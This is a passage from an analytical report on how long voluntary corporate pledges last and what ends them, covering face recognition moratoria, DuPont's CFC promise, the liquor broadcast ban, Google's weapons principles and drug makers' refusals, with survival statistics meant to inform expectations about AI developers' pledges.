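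Clearview AI, which matches faces against billions of photos collected from the internet, told the BBC in March 2023 that it had run nearly a million searches for American police. Three police forces in Ontario use software from Idemia, a French company, according to Biometric Update's *Edmonton police first to to test facial recognition body cams from Axon*. Axon doesn't make its own face recognition model, and for the Edmonton trial it used software from Corsight AI, an Israeli company that also supplied police in Essex, England.

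It is hard to tell whether police use of face recognition fell after the June 2020 pledges, because American police forces don't report their searches to any national register. Clearview's figure is a running total, and the company has an interest in looking popular. The figure also doesn't show whether other suppliers lost business.

The partial evidence suggests the pledges had little effect on ordinary searches of photo databases. Microsoft had no American police departments as customers, and IBM kept supporting its existing clients. Only Amazon's moratorium clearly denied police a product they could otherwise have used. Detroit's police, who had spent an estimated $1.8 million on another supplier's system since 2017, used it in 117 investigations in 2020. A department that lost access to Amazon's Rekognition could also turn to specialist suppliers.

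Where police use fell, local law is a more likely cause than the companies' promises. Several states and dozens of cities have tried to restrict the technology, and a city's ban stops its police from using any supplier's software. The European Union has banned real-time face scanning by police in public places except in cases of serious crime. In Britain, which has no such ban, police used the technology to make about 1,300 arrests in the two years to December 2025, and the government was considering wider use.

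Body cameras are the exception because police could not easily have bought face recognition for them from a company other than Axon. Axon supplied most of the largest American police agencies, and its main rival was holding back too. Amazon also held back, for at least four years by its own account, but police could buy face searches from many other companies. Edmonton's police announced that they were the first department to put face recognition on officers' cameras, according to The Record's *Canadian police department becomes first to trial body cameras*. The announcement came more than six years after Axon's pledge. Poor accuracy probably accounts for some of the delay, since faces are much harder to recognize in footage from a moving camera in bad light than in a mugshot.

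## Four more pledges that widen the sample

In 1975 DuPont, the world's largest maker of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), promised to stop producing them if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health by destroying the ozone layer. AI developers' pledges to pause are conditional in the same way. DuPont argued for almost thirteen years that the evidence was not good enough, then announced in March 1988 that it would stop making CFCs.

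Of the other three pledges, two ended differently and one is still in force. American liquor makers kept their advertisements off radio and television for decades, until one company broke the pledge. Google promised not to build AI for weapons and withdrew the promise less than seven years later. Drug makers have refused since 2011 to supply drugs for executions.

| Pledge | Start | Terms | Tested? | End | Main cause of the end |
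|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DuPont, CFCs | June 30, 1975 | Stop production if evidence shows a health hazard | Yes | Trigger accepted March 24, 1988 | New evidence, once a treaty had made stopping affordable |
| Liquor makers, broadcast advertising | 1936 (radio), 1948 (television) | No advertisements for spirits | Yes | November 7, 1996 | Seagram's defection |
| Google, weapons and surveillance AI | June 7, 2018 | No set term | Yes | February 4, 2025 | Competition and national security, by Google's account |
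| Drug makers, executions | 2011 onward | No sales to prisons for executions | Yes, at very little cost | Still in force | None |

### What DuPont promised

CFCs hardly react with anything at ground level, which made them safe to use in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and foam. The same stability lets them drift intact into the stratosphere. In 1974 two chemists at the University of California, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, proposed that ultraviolet light in the stratosphere would break chlorine atoms off the CFCs. Each chlorine atom could then turn many ozone molecules into ordinary oxygen, because the reaction leaves the chlorine unchanged and able to react again. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light would reach the ground and cause more skin cancer.

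DuPont had more than half of American CFC capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's, according to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), a history of the company's strategy. In a *New York Times* advertisement on June 30, 1975, DuPont wrote that if "reputable evidence" showed a health hazard from ozone depletion, "we are prepared to stop production of the offending compounds". The quotation comes from *Du Pont*, a Greenpeace paper hostile to the company. In an advertisement that year, DuPont also warned against letting "a valuable industry" be "hypothesized out of existence", according to EIA's *The man who helped alert the world to a looming disaster*.

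Company officials did not always describe the trigger the same way. Maxwell and Briscoe quote a version from October 1975 in which DuPont would stop if "credible research demonstrated a significant threat to health or the environment". That version added the environment but required the threat to be significant. Neither version specified how much ozone loss would be enough, or whether a forecast would count or only a measurement. DuPont named no outside body to judge whether the condition had been met, so it would decide for itself.

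### Thirteen years of insufficient evidence

DuPont and other chemical companies paid for academic research on the ozone theory, and asked Congress and regulators to wait two or three years for the results. Richard Ward, a DuPont researcher, defended the delay in *The Future of Fluorocarbons* (1976), addressed to the perfume industry. He calculated that waiting until 1978 would deplete the world's ozone by at most an extra 0.5%. American spray cans alone would account for about 0.1%, which would expose a person to as much extra ultraviolet light as moving eight miles south. DuPont had begun looking for substitutes in case it needed them, but Ward saw no good reason yet to stop using the existing chemicals.

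In 1975 Johnson Wax, a consumer products company, announced that it would take CFCs out of its spray cans. Other customers followed, which put up to a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. The US government banned most CFC aerosols in 1978, but European producers kept selling them. Maxwell and Briscoe report an estimate that DuPont and other US makers lost 20% of the global market because of the ban. The lost demand also left American factories with too much capacity, so CFC prices did not rise in real terms for more than a decade.

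By 1980 the evidence arguably met the condition. The National Academy of Sciences had forecast that CFCs would eventually destroy 16% of the ozone layer, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed to restrict their other uses. DuPont replied that nobody had yet detected any depletion, and it helped found the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy to lobby against the new rules.

For a few years its caution looked reasonable. In 1982 and 1983 the Academy lowered its forecast to between 2% and 4%, and the Reagan administration had little interest in further regulation. DuPont then stopped funding its search for substitutes, on which it had spent about $70 million in the late 1970s (Falkner 2005, *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*). This makes its pledge look weaker, because a company that expected to have to stop would have kept looking for a substitute. Richard Heckert, who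 later became chairman, wrote that the substitutes could never compete because they cost more.

In 1985 British scientists reported that a large part of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring. Researchers disagreed about the cause, but the "ozone hole" revived public interest. The following summer two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mack McFarland, modeled what would happen if CFC production continued to grow, and found significant ozone loss in almost every scenario.

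DuPont changed its policy that September without invoking its pledge. In a statement signed by Joseph Glas, the head of its CFC division, DuPont said current emissions posed "no immediate hazard" but it would be prudent to limit them worldwide. It added that substitutes could be on sale in about five years if regulators or the market gave companies a reason to make them. A year later 24 countries and the European Commission signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty that required CFC production to fall by half by about the end of the century.

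### Twenty days in March 1988

In February 1988 three US senators asked DuPont to stop making CFCs, according to *Additional Dates of Interest*, a chronology on the New Jersey Institute of Technology's website. Heckert refused on March 4, writing that DuPont stood by its 1975 commitment but that "scientific evidence does not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions".

On March 15 the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group of scientists organized by NASA, reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7% to 3%, and by up to 6% in winter. Existing models had predicted losses only in the long term. DuPont's policy statement announcing a complete phase-out is dated March 24, nine days after the panel reported and twenty days after Heckert's refusal. (Maxwell and Briscoe write that management decided in less than a week, which may refer to the internal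 decision.)

McFarland, a DuPont scientist and the panel's only member from industry, presumably knew roughly what the panel would report when Heckert wrote to the senators, but may have been unable to discuss the findings before publication. Still, the refusal shows that outsiders may learn little from a company's judgment of whether its pledge's condition has been met, even a few days before the company changes its mind.

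The phase-out was also slower than the word "stop" had suggested in 1975. Glas described it in *Du Pont's position on CFCs* as an orderly transition to be finished by the turn of the century. In October 1991 the company brought its date forward to 1996, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Accelerate CFC Phase-Out* (1991). President George H. W. Bush then set a deadline of the end of 1995 for all American producers. That was more than twenty years after the advertisement, and almost eight years after DuPont accepted that the evidence was good enough.

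How to code DuPont's pledge depends on what counts as reputable evidence. If only a measured loss of ozone outside Antarctica counts, DuPont accepted its trigger within nine days. If the Academy's forecast was enough, the company ignored its trigger for about eight years. Either way, DuPont never withdrew or openly narrowed the promise, and the pledge was tested throughout.

### Evidence, treaty or profit

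DuPont has always said that it followed the science. Dwight Bedsole, a DuPont manager, told Congress that nobody discussed the financial effects during the week of the decision. Almost twenty years later, in *Statement of Mack McFarland, Ph.D* (2007), McFarland told another committee that DuPont had acted "voluntarily and unilaterally", more than two years before governments agreed to a full phase-out. The timing supports them, since the announcement came straight after the panel's report and no law yet required DuPont to go beyond the treaty's 50% cut.

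But the report did not force DuPont to act. Falkner points out that its evidence was inconclusive and that it recommended no particular policy. The company could have argued that the Montreal Protocol was a reasonable compromise, as most industries that used CFCs continued to do. Maxwell and Briscoe think that the important decision came in 1986, when DuPont began to move toward substitutes, and that the panel only made it move faster.

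By then, regulation had made the future of CFCs look poor. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, had sued the EPA and won a settlement that required the agency to make a decision on domestic production. A purely American rule would have repeated DuPont's experience with spray cans, where European rivals stayed in the market. NRDC's *Clean Air Warrior* argues that this prospect helped persuade the Reagan administration to support a treaty. DuPont's support for the treaty also depended on assurances that its terms would give European producers no advantage. After Montreal, an executive at the British producer ICI said the phase-out announcement was no great change, because it had been clear that CFCs would eventually go.

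DuPont's critics prefer profit as the explanation. CFCs were earning little by the 1980s. The company expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, and few competitors had the skill and money to make them. At five times the price, a company can lose 80% of its volume and take in the same revenue, though not the same profit, because the substitutes also cost more to make. Greenpeace's paper quotes Glas as saying that regulating most of a $3 billion market out of existence would create "a tremendous market potential".

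An EPA team made a lower estimate of the substitutes' cost, three to five times that of CFCs, according to Andersen, Sherman and colleagues (2018) in *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances*. Some skeptics went much further than Greenpeace, claiming that the producers had invented the ozone problem to sell new chemicals as their patents expired. DuPont's conduct contradicts this, since the company spent 1975 to 1985 trying to discredit the theory.

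The profits were also far from certain in 1988. Grist (2011), relying on the historian Edward Parson, argues that no economically viable substitutes existed when governments agreed on the rules. Some of DuPont's hopes failed. Electronics makers switched to cleaning circuit boards with water or stopped needing to clean them. Congress taxed the extra profits on the remaining CFCs and set an end date for some of the substitutes. Andersen and colleagues estimate that by 2017 only about 15% of the former uses had moved to the fluorinated chemicals that companies like DuPont sold.

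These explanations are more compatible than the dispute suggests. Customers wouldn't pay five times as much for a substitute while they could still buy the original, so the profit depended on the treaty. The panel's report made it likely that governments would tighten the treaty, and one DuPont executive argued that if the company didn't announce a phase-out, a rival would do so and take the credit.

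Comparing DuPont's decisions in 1980 and 1988 helps separate the effect of evidence from that of cost. In 1980 DuPont lobbied against regulation. It had a serious forecast of harm, but there was no treaty and its substitutes could not compete. By 1988 it had evidence of harm, a treaty that bound its main rivals and a possible market for substitutes, and it decided to stop making CFCs. The comparison can't fully separate the two effects because the evidence had also improved, and a measured loss is more convincing than a forecast. Still, it suggests that DuPont acted when it did because of the evidence, and that the treaty and the substitutes made acting affordable.

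Two of DuPont's four American competitors, Pennwalt and Allied-Signal, had said by August that they would also leave the business, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Industry scrambles to find ozone-safe CFC substitutes*. Germany's largest producer, Hoechst, endorsed a phase-out in December. CFCs provided only 0.5% of Hoechst's turnover, as Falkner notes, so it had little reason to endure a campaign against it. DuPont's rivals expected governments to make them stop soon anyway, unlike Smith & Wesson's rivals, which had taken its customers when it restrained itself.

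### The liquor industry's broadcast ban

American makers of spirits agreed through their trade association not to advertise on radio from 1936 and on television from 1948. Prohibition had ended only in 1933, and the companies did not want to give its supporters a reason to demand new restrictions. The pledge covered advertising, not sales, so it is a looser match for a product moratorium than DuPont's. But it is the only long-lived pledge in the sample that a whole industry made together and then abandoned.

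The agreement was voluntary, and the association could not fine a member that broke it. It probably lasted so long because every spirits maker gave up the same advertising, so none put itself at a disadvantage by complying. Many broadcasters also refused such advertisements, so a company that broke the agreement might have found few stations willing to run them.

Beer and wine makers had never joined the ban, and they advertised freely on television while sales of spirits declined from about 1980 onward. The ban therefore came to protect the distillers' competitors in the wider alcohol market. It didn't put distillers at a disadvantage to one another, but they were losing a generation of drinkers to beers such as Budweiser.

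Seagram, one of the largest distillers, broke the ban in June 1996 with commercials for its Crown Royal whisky on a television station in Corpus Christi, Texas. It argued that a standard serving of spirits contains as much alcohol as a beer or a glass of wine, and that the law treated all three as alcohol. The other companies then had to either join Seagram or let it advertise alone. On November 7, about five months after the first commercial, the Distilled Spirits Council of the United States dropped the ban for all its members, also citing equal treatment with beer and wine.

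One company therefore ended a restraint that had lasted 48 years on television and 60 on radio. The pledge was tested, although nobody can say how much the distillers lost by keeping it. It should count as one case rather than one for each distiller.

President Clinton criticized the distillers' decision to end their pledge, and the national broadcast networks continued to refuse liquor commercials, so distillers had to use cable channels and local stations. NBC agreed to accept the commercials in December 2001 but reversed itself the following March after protests from Congress and health groups. The broadcasters' refusal lasted years longer than the distillers' pledge. The broadcasters had less to gain from ending it, and their government licenses made them more cautious about angering politicians.

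### Google's weapons pledge

In 2018 several thousand Google employees signed a letter protesting Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used the company's AI to analyze drone footage. Some resigned. Google said it would not renew the contract, and on June 7 its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published AI principles, including a list of applications the company would not pursue.

The list ruled out weapons, other technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people", and surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". Pichai set no end date and attached no condition about competitors. He added that Google would keep working with governments and the military in other areas, such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

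That October, within months of making the pledge, Google withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. It also said it lacked some of the security certifications the contract required, so it might not have won. The principles may therefore have cost it less than $10 billion, but Amazon and Microsoft stayed in the bidding.

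Google later took on a good deal of military business that it considered compatible with the list. In 2021 it and Amazon won a $1.2 billion cloud contract with the Israeli government, and in December 2022 it was one of four companies to share a Pentagon cloud program worth up to $9 billion. Employees who opposed the Israeli contract said it broke the spirit of the principles. Google answered that the contract was not aimed at military work involving weapons or intelligence. Causing injury is not the "principal purpose" of general computing services, so the wording allowed most of what a military buys from a cloud company.

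On February 4, 2025, Google removed the list. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, explained the new principles in a blog post. They cited "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" and argued that democracies should lead it, with companies and governments working together to support national security. In the revised principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for international law and human rights, but it no longer names any application it will refuse.

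The promise had lasted 6.7 years. The stated reason for ending it was competition, and the timing is consistent with that. OpenAI had already narrowed its own restrictions on January 10, 2024, when it deleted a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy but kept a ban on using its models to develop or use weapons. OpenAI said it wanted clearer rules and that some national security work, such as helping the Pentagon's research agency with cybersecurity, fitted its mission. By December, it was working with the defense company Anduril on systems to stop drone attacks. Meta and Anthropic had also opened their models to American defense agencies in late 2024.

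Weaker pressure from employees probably mattered too. Google made the promise because its employees were in revolt and it feared losing scarce researchers. In April 2024 it dismissed about 50 workers after protests against the Israeli contract, which suggests that it was by then much less afraid of employee unrest. Smith & Wesson's agreement had similarly lapsed after the lawsuits that produced it lost their force.

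### Drug makers and executions

Most American states that carry out executions use lethal injection, and they chose ordinary hospital anesthetics and sedatives for it. In January 2011 Hospira, the only American maker of the anesthetic sodium thiopental, stopped producing it. The company had planned to make the drug in Italy, but the Italian authorities wanted a guarantee that none of it would be used in executions, and Hospira could not give one.

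Several states switched to pentobarbital, made by the Danish company Lundbeck. Lundbeck objected, but at first said it could not control where wholesalers sold the drug. But in July 2011, under pressure from campaigners and investors, it replaced general wholesalers with a single distributor, which reviewed each order and turned away prisons in states that carried out executions. Buyers had to sign a promise not to resell the drug without permission.

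This design made the pledge much stronger than a statement of policy, because a prison had to deceive someone to get the drug. An AI developer has similar control over a model it runs on its own servers, but loses that control if it publishes the weights. Other companies copied the arrangement. When Pfizer restricted seven products in May 2016, the campaign group Reprieve said every approved American source of the usual execution drugs was now closed. The European Union had added legal force in December 2011 by controlling exports of some of the drugs.

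The companies gave up almost no revenue. Texas paid about $1,300 for the drugs used in an execution in 2011. At that price, the drugs for all 43 executions in the United States in 2012 would have brought manufacturers a total of about $56,000. Their sales to hospitals were worth vastly more, and executions put those sales at risk. In 2013 Missouri planned to use the anesthetic propofol, most of which came from Europe. European officials could have restricted exports, leaving American hospitals short, and the governor called off the execution. The pledge counts as tested, but keeping it was almost certainly more profitable than breaking it.

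No major manufacturer is known to have reversed its refusal, although some of the drugs have changed owners. Lundbeck sold its pentobarbital business later in 2011 and required the buyer to keep the restrictions. Pfizer took over Hospira in 2015 and adopted a stricter policy the next year. The restraint had lasted more than 15 years by December 2026, counting from the start of Lundbeck's new system.

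Prisons sometimes got around the controls. In 2017 the distributor McKesson accused Arkansas of buying a muscle relaxant without disclosing that it was for executions, and the state executed four people that April. These breaches don't end the pledge, because buyers committed them rather than manufacturers, but they show that a company can keep its word and still have its product used in an execution.

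States also found other suppliers. Texas, Missouri and Georgia turned to compounding pharmacies, small businesses that mix drugs to order and have no hospital sales in Europe to protect. Many states also passed laws to keep their suppliers' names secret. The federal government obtained pentobarbital in a similar way and carried out 13 executions between July 2020 and January 2021.

Other states changed their method of execution. Alabama used nitrogen gas in January 2024, and South Carolina used a firing squad in March 2025. Executions nationwide fell from 43 in 2012 to 20 in 2016, partly because states could not get drugs and partly because courts were imposing fewer death sentences. By 2025 the annual number was above 40 again, though the manufacturers still refused to supply drugs for executions.

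## Estimating how long pledges last and what ends them

The gun, seed, face recognition and other cases include eleven pledges with usable dates, enough for a rough estimate of how long such promises last. The estimate depends heavily on what counts as an end, so the table dates each pledge in two ways. Under late coding, a pledge ends only when the company openly withdraws it or plainly resumes what it had given up. Early coding also counts the first narrowing or disputed breach as an end. Durations are in years, counted up to December 2026, and a plus sign marks a pledge that had not ended by then.

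| Pledge | Start | Early end | Late end | Tested? | Main cause of the earliest end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith & Wesson | March 2000 | April 2000 (0.07) | August 2001 (1.4) | Partly | Boycott by buyers and dealers |
| Monsanto | October 1999 | 2005 (6.0) | None (27.2+) | No | Unexplained rewording |
| Google, weapons | June 2018 | 2021 (3.0) | February 2025 (6.7) | Yes | Competition |
| Axon | June 2019 | December 2025 (6.4) | December 2025 (6.4) | Yes | Better technology |
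| IBM | June 2020 | August 2023 (3.2) | None (6.5+) | Probably | A large new contract |
| Amazon | June 2020 | June 2020 (0.04) | None (6.5+) | Yes | Rewording by the company |
| Microsoft | June 2020 | None (6.5+) | None (6.5+) | Yes | None |
| Meta | November 2021 | January 2026 (4.2) | None (5.1+) | Yes | A new product |
| DuPont | June 1975 | 1980 (5.0) | Trigger met, March 1988 (12.7) | Yes | Rivals free to sell |
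| Liquor makers | 1948 | June 1996 (48) | November 1996 (48) | Yes | Seagram's defection |
| Drug makers | July 2011 | None (15.4+) | None (15.4+) | Yes, cheaply | None |

Several entries required a judgment. Under late coding, Axon's Edmonton trial counts as a resumption even though the company sold no product there, because Smith wrote that it had "paused facial recognition efforts in 2019" and was now resuming its evaluation. The early end date for Google's pledge is that of its Israeli cloud contract, which Google employees said broke the spirit of the company's principles. Under late coding, DuPont kept its pledge, because it accepted that the condition it had set was met. The liquor makers' start date is that of their television pledge, which came twelve years after their radio pledge. The table omits AstraZeneca's promise because it nearly duplicates Monsanto's.

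The early end date for IBM's pledge is based on the £54.7 million Home Office contract that ID Tech's *IBM Selected to Take Over UK Home Office's Biometric Project* (2023) reported on August 2. A stricter coder could choose an earlier £7 million contract, which the Home Office signed about two months after IBM's pledge. Biometric Update's *Home Office signs £7M deal with IBM to build controversial biometric database* describes that contract as being for a platform to search police databases. But the police database's own algorithm would do the matching, so IBM was not clearly selling face recognition.

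### Why unfinished pledges matter

Under late coding, seven of the eleven pledges never failed, so nobody knows how long they would have lasted. Leaving them out makes the average too short. Among the first eight pledges in the table, the three that ended (Smith & Wesson's, Google's and Axon's) lasted 4.8 years on average. That average excludes Monsanto's pledge, which has lasted 27 years, because it has not ended. Treating the other five pledges as if they ended in December 2026 raises the average to 8.3 years, which is still too short.

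A better method uses the time each pledge has survived without guessing when it will end. It divides the number of endings by the total years that all the pledges were in force, which gives the hazard rate, the yearly chance of an ending. For the first eight pledges under late coding, the steps are:

1. Add the years in force: 1.4 + 27.2 + 6.7 + 6.4 + 6.5 + 6.5 + 6.5 + 5.1 = 66.3.
2. Divide the three endings by that total: 3 / 66.3 = 0.045, or about 4.5% a year.
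3. Divide 0.693 by the hazard rate to get the median duration: 15.3 years.

If the hazard rate *h* stays constant, the share of pledges still in force after *t* years is e^(−*ht*), which falls to one half when *ht* equals 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2.

Under early coding, the same eight pledges have seven endings in a combined 29.4 years, which gives an estimated median duration of 2.9 years. The definition of an ending therefore changes the estimate by a factor of five.

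Early coding is perhaps too harsh. It treats Amazon's moratorium as ending after 16 days because of wording that may only have been a lawyer's rewording of a blog post. It also treats Monsanto's pledge as ending over three words that the company withdrew and apologized for, though Down To Earth's *Ban terminator* reported at the time that the company had "reneged". A middle coding ignores these two changes, as well as Smith & Wesson's clarification and Google's Israeli contract. It still counts IBM's 2023 contract, Meta's code and the FBI's use of Amazon's software (after 3.6 years) as endings. That gives six endings in 59.2 years and a median of 6.8 years.

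### How much the choice of cases changes the estimate

Each cell below gives the median duration in years, followed by the number of endings and the total years in force. The middle coding uses the date DuPont itself gave for its trigger.

| Cases included | Late coding | Middle coding | Early coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eleven | 24.7 (4 in 142.4) | 13.4 (7 in 135.3) | 7.5 (9 in 97.8) |
| Without the liquor makers | 21.8 (3 in 94.4) | 10.1 (6 in 87.3) | 4.3 (8 in 49.8) |
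| First eight | 15.3 (3 in 66.3) | 6.8 (6 in 59.2) | 2.9 (7 in 29.4) |
| First eight without Monsanto | 9.0 (3 in 39.1) | 3.7 (6 in 32.0) | 2.7 (6 in 23.4) |
| Same, also without Smith & Wesson | 13.1 (2 in 37.7) | 4.2 (5 in 30.6) | 3.2 (5 in 23.3) |

The fourth row is the best starting point for judging a promise that one company makes about a product it could sell. It leaves out Monsanto, which had no sterile seeds, and the liquor makers, whose pledge was industry-wide and covered only advertising. It also leaves out DuPont, which kept selling CFCs while its pledge was in force, and the drug makers, who earned almost nothing from the sales they refused. Leaving out the drug makers is the most debatable choice, because the row includes Amazon and Microsoft, which also gave up only a small part of their business. Adding the drug makers back raises the late median from 9.0 to 12.6 years.

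Because so few pledges have ended, reclassifying one can change the result substantially. If Edmonton was only research and Axon's pledge still stands, the late median for the seven pledges in that row rises to 13.9 years. A launch by Meta could lower the median. *Meta to add facial recognition technology to its smart glasses* (Oman Observer, February 2026) reported that the company planned to add the feature "as soon as this year". The code that *WIRED* later found was inactive, so late coding treats Meta's restraint as still in force. If Meta had launched the feature by December, the median would be 6.8 years.

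The dates of the last confirmations affect the estimate less. Amazon's face recognition moratorium was still in the service terms of AWS, its cloud business, in May 2026, almost two years after the company's last statement to reporters. Microsoft's *Transparency note* still barred American police departments from its face recognition services in June 2026. IBM's pledge has no confirmation after 2023. Counting these three companies' pledges only up to their last confirmations lowers the late median only from 9.0 to 8.0 years.

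Reuters' *Amazon extends moratorium on police use of facial recognition software* (2021) reports that Amazon extended its one-year moratorium "until further notice". A coder could therefore record two promises, one kept in full and one still in force. Under late coding, splitting the moratorium this way does not change the hazard rate, because the total years and the number of endings stay the same.

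### How wide the range is

Even with every coding decision settled, three endings are too few to estimate the hazard rate precisely. If pledges end at random at a constant rate, the 95% confidence interval for the expected number of endings runs from 0.62 to 8.77. Dividing these limits by the seven pledges' combined 39.1 years in force gives a hazard rate between 1.6% and 22% a year, and a median pledge length between 3.1 and 44 years.

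The same calculation gives a range of 1.7 to 10 years under middle coding and 1.2 to 7.4 years under early coding. These ranges are narrower only because more events count as endings, and a coder who chose the wrong events would get a precise estimate of something other than how long pledges last. The ranges also leave out uncertainty about which cases belong in the sample.

### A survival curve

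The Kaplan-Meier method estimates what share of pledges lasts to each age without assuming a constant hazard rate. At each age when a pledge ends, the method multiplies the previous share by the fraction of pledges under observation that survived. A pledge is under observation until it ends or its record runs out. The table shows the estimates for all eleven pledges under late coding.

| Years since the promise | Pledge that ended | Pledges under observation | Fraction surviving | Estimated share still in force |
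|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | Smith & Wesson | 11 | 10/11 | 91% |
| 6.4 | Axon | 9 | 8/9 | 81% |
| 6.7 | Google | 5 | 4/5 | 65% |
| 48 | Liquor makers | 1 | 0/1 | 0% |

About 65% of pledges last at least seven years on this estimate, with a 95% range of roughly 23% to 88%. The final fall to zero means very little, because by then only the liquor makers' pledge was still under observation.

The end of Google's pledge at 6.7 years has an unusually large effect on the seven-year estimate because the data stop in December 2026. The three pledges from June 2020 were only 6.5 years old by then, so only five pledges were under observation at 6.7 years. If all three last until March 2027, there will be eight, and the estimate will rise from 65% to 71% without any company changing its behavior.

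Under early coding, the share of pledges still in force drops to 82% within the first month, 45% after five years and 27% after seven (range 7% to 54%). The median is five years, shorter than the 7.5 years from the constant-hazard formula, which gives more weight to the liquor makers' 48 years.

### Why the risk probably changes over time

A constant hazard rate means that a pledge still in force is as likely to end in its first month as in a month ten years later. The endings under early coding don't fit this well. Amazon and Smith & Wesson both narrowed their promises within 26 days, and none of the other nine pledges ended for almost three years. With a constant hazard rate of 9.2% a year, the chance of two or more endings among eleven pledges in the first 26 days is about 1 in 400. Pledges seem to face a separate risk in the first few weeks, when lawyers and sales staff find out what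 a public announcement forbids.

Under late coding, the risk of a pledge ending appears to fall with age. In their first seven years, the eleven pledges had three endings over a combined 67 years, or 4.5% a year. After that, they had one ending over a combined 75 years, or 1.3% a year. This may be because pledges that were always easy to keep last longer, not because pledges get stronger with age. Suppose half of all pledges are weak, with a 30% yearly risk of ending, and half are strong, with a 2% risk. The average risk starts at 16% but falls to about 7.5% after five years, because most of the weak pledges have ended.

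Whether a promise ends may depend more on the year than on the promise's age. Google withdrew its list in February 2025, Axon began its trial that December, and Meta's code appeared in January 2026. The companies made their promises in three different years, but all three promises ended within the same twelve months. American politics had shifted, and investment in AI was growing quickly. Averaging over 2018 to 2026 could therefore underestimate the risk that a promise ends under conditions like those of 2025.

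### The June 2020 pledges are not separate evidence

IBM, Amazon and Microsoft made their promises within four days of each other, during the same protests and about the same product. Under late coding, they contribute 19.5 of the 39.1 years in the seven-pledge sample, and none of their three pledges ends. If these companies kept their promises for the same reasons, counting each as a full, separate case makes moratoria look more durable than they are.

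The usual correction for related cases reduces the three pledges' years in force. This lowers the median under late coding from 9.0 years to 7.3 if the correlation between their outcomes is 0.3, and to 6.3 if it is 0.8. The correlation also depends on the coding. Under late coding all three pledges have the same outcome, but under early coding Amazon's lasted 16 days, IBM's lasted 3.2 years and Microsoft's is still in force.

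Axon's and Meta's promises are not fully independent of these either, since all five companies were responding to criticism of face recognition. No correction for this is reliable with so few cases, so it is safer to treat the sample as about five independent pledges, not seven, and to expect the true range to be wider than the one calculated above.

### What ended the pledges

The causes below cover the nine endings under early coding. Each has one main cause, and some had others that contributed.

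| Cause | Main cause for | Also contributed to |
|---|---|---|
| Customers left | Smith & Wesson | None |
| Rivals moved first or stayed free to sell | Liquor makers, Google, DuPont | None |
| Change of government | None | Smith & Wesson, Meta |
| New leadership or a new market | IBM, Meta | Smith & Wesson |
| Better technology | Axon | Meta |
| The original pressure faded | None | Smith & Wesson, Google, Axon, Meta |
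| Rewording with no clear outside cause | Monsanto, Amazon | None |

Fading pressure contributed to four of the nine endings, more than anything else in the table, though it was never the main cause. Smith & Wesson had made its promise under the threat of lawsuits, Google under pressure from its employees, and Axon on the advice of an ethics board from which eight members later resigned. Each promise became easier to abandon once the people who had demanded it lost influence.

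Smith & Wesson's agreement ended for several reasons. NRA-ILA credited the change of administration, and noted that Bob Scott, a Smith & Wesson vice-president until 1999, returned as president after the sale. The company was then dealing with a new administration, and its own leader had not signed the promise. But the boycott came before these changes, so it remains the main cause.

Meta's return to face recognition also depended on technology. According to Biometric Update's *Meta plans launch of facial recognition to smart glasses in dynamic political* (2026), the company tried to include it in the first version of its Ray-Ban glasses in 2021, but gave up because of technical difficulties and ethical questions. Meta was therefore considering a new use for face recognition in the same year that it shut down photo tagging. It may have kept face recognition out of its glasses partly because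 the technology didn't work well enough yet.

In the strict sense, competition ended a pledge when the company dropped it because rivals were gaining, or were likely to gain, from doing what it refused to do. The liquor makers are the clearest example, and Google itself cited competition. DuPont belongs here only if the 1980 forecast met the condition in its pledge, because no treaty yet limited its European rivals. Smith & Wesson does not quite fit, because buyers were punishing it for signing, although they could do this easily only because rival gunmakers had not signed.

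By this definition, competition was the main cause of two of the four endings under late coding and three of the nine under early coding. Of the seven pledges that make the best starting point, only Google's ended mainly because of competition. One such ending in 39.1 years is a hazard rate of 2.6% a year, with a 95% range from below 0.1% to 14%. Even this low rate could be misleading, because rivals did not threaten the companies' main businesses for most of those years.

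### What the lasting pledges had in common

A pledge could last even when rivals were free to sell. Specialist companies sold facial recognition to police throughout Amazon's and Microsoft's moratoria, but neither Amazon nor Microsoft is known to have returned to that market. Both, like the drug makers, had little to gain from the sales they refused.

Whether the liquor makers and DuPont held back depended more on what their rivals did. The liquor makers' ban ended within five months of the first company breaking it, and DuPont agreed to stop making CFCs after a treaty had limited its main competitors too.

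Amazon and Microsoft also wrote their promises into their contracts with customers. Anyone who sets up Microsoft's face recognition service must agree that it won't be used by or for an American police department. In 2024 Microsoft also barred police anywhere in the world from using its Azure OpenAI service for real-time face recognition on mobile cameras, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft further limits law enforcement use of its facial recognition*. People are less likely to forget a promise in a contract than one made in a speech, and outsiders can find evidence that a contract has changed.

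But contracts can contain exceptions. Amazon's terms bar police departments from using face comparison in criminal investigations, but another clause requires "law enforcement agencies" that use Rekognition for such investigations to publicly describe their use of face recognition. The clauses are easiest to reconcile if some agencies, perhaps federal ones, do not count as police departments. Under Microsoft's notice, its ban will last until "strong regulation" is enacted, whereas its president had promised in 2020 to wait for a national law. A state law might satisfy the newer wording, though Microsoft has not claimed that one does.

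The clearest difference between the pledges that lasted and those that ended is how close the restraint came to the company's main business. Smith & Wesson restricted its handguns, Axon restricted its body cameras, and the distillers restricted advertising of their main product. Under late coding, all three of these pledges ended, compared with one of the other eight. If closeness to the main business made no difference, the chance that all three would be among the four that ended would be about 1 in 41. That figure overstates the evidence, because it is easy to find a feature that separates eleven cases after seeing how they turned out.

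## What AI developers promised and what they have done

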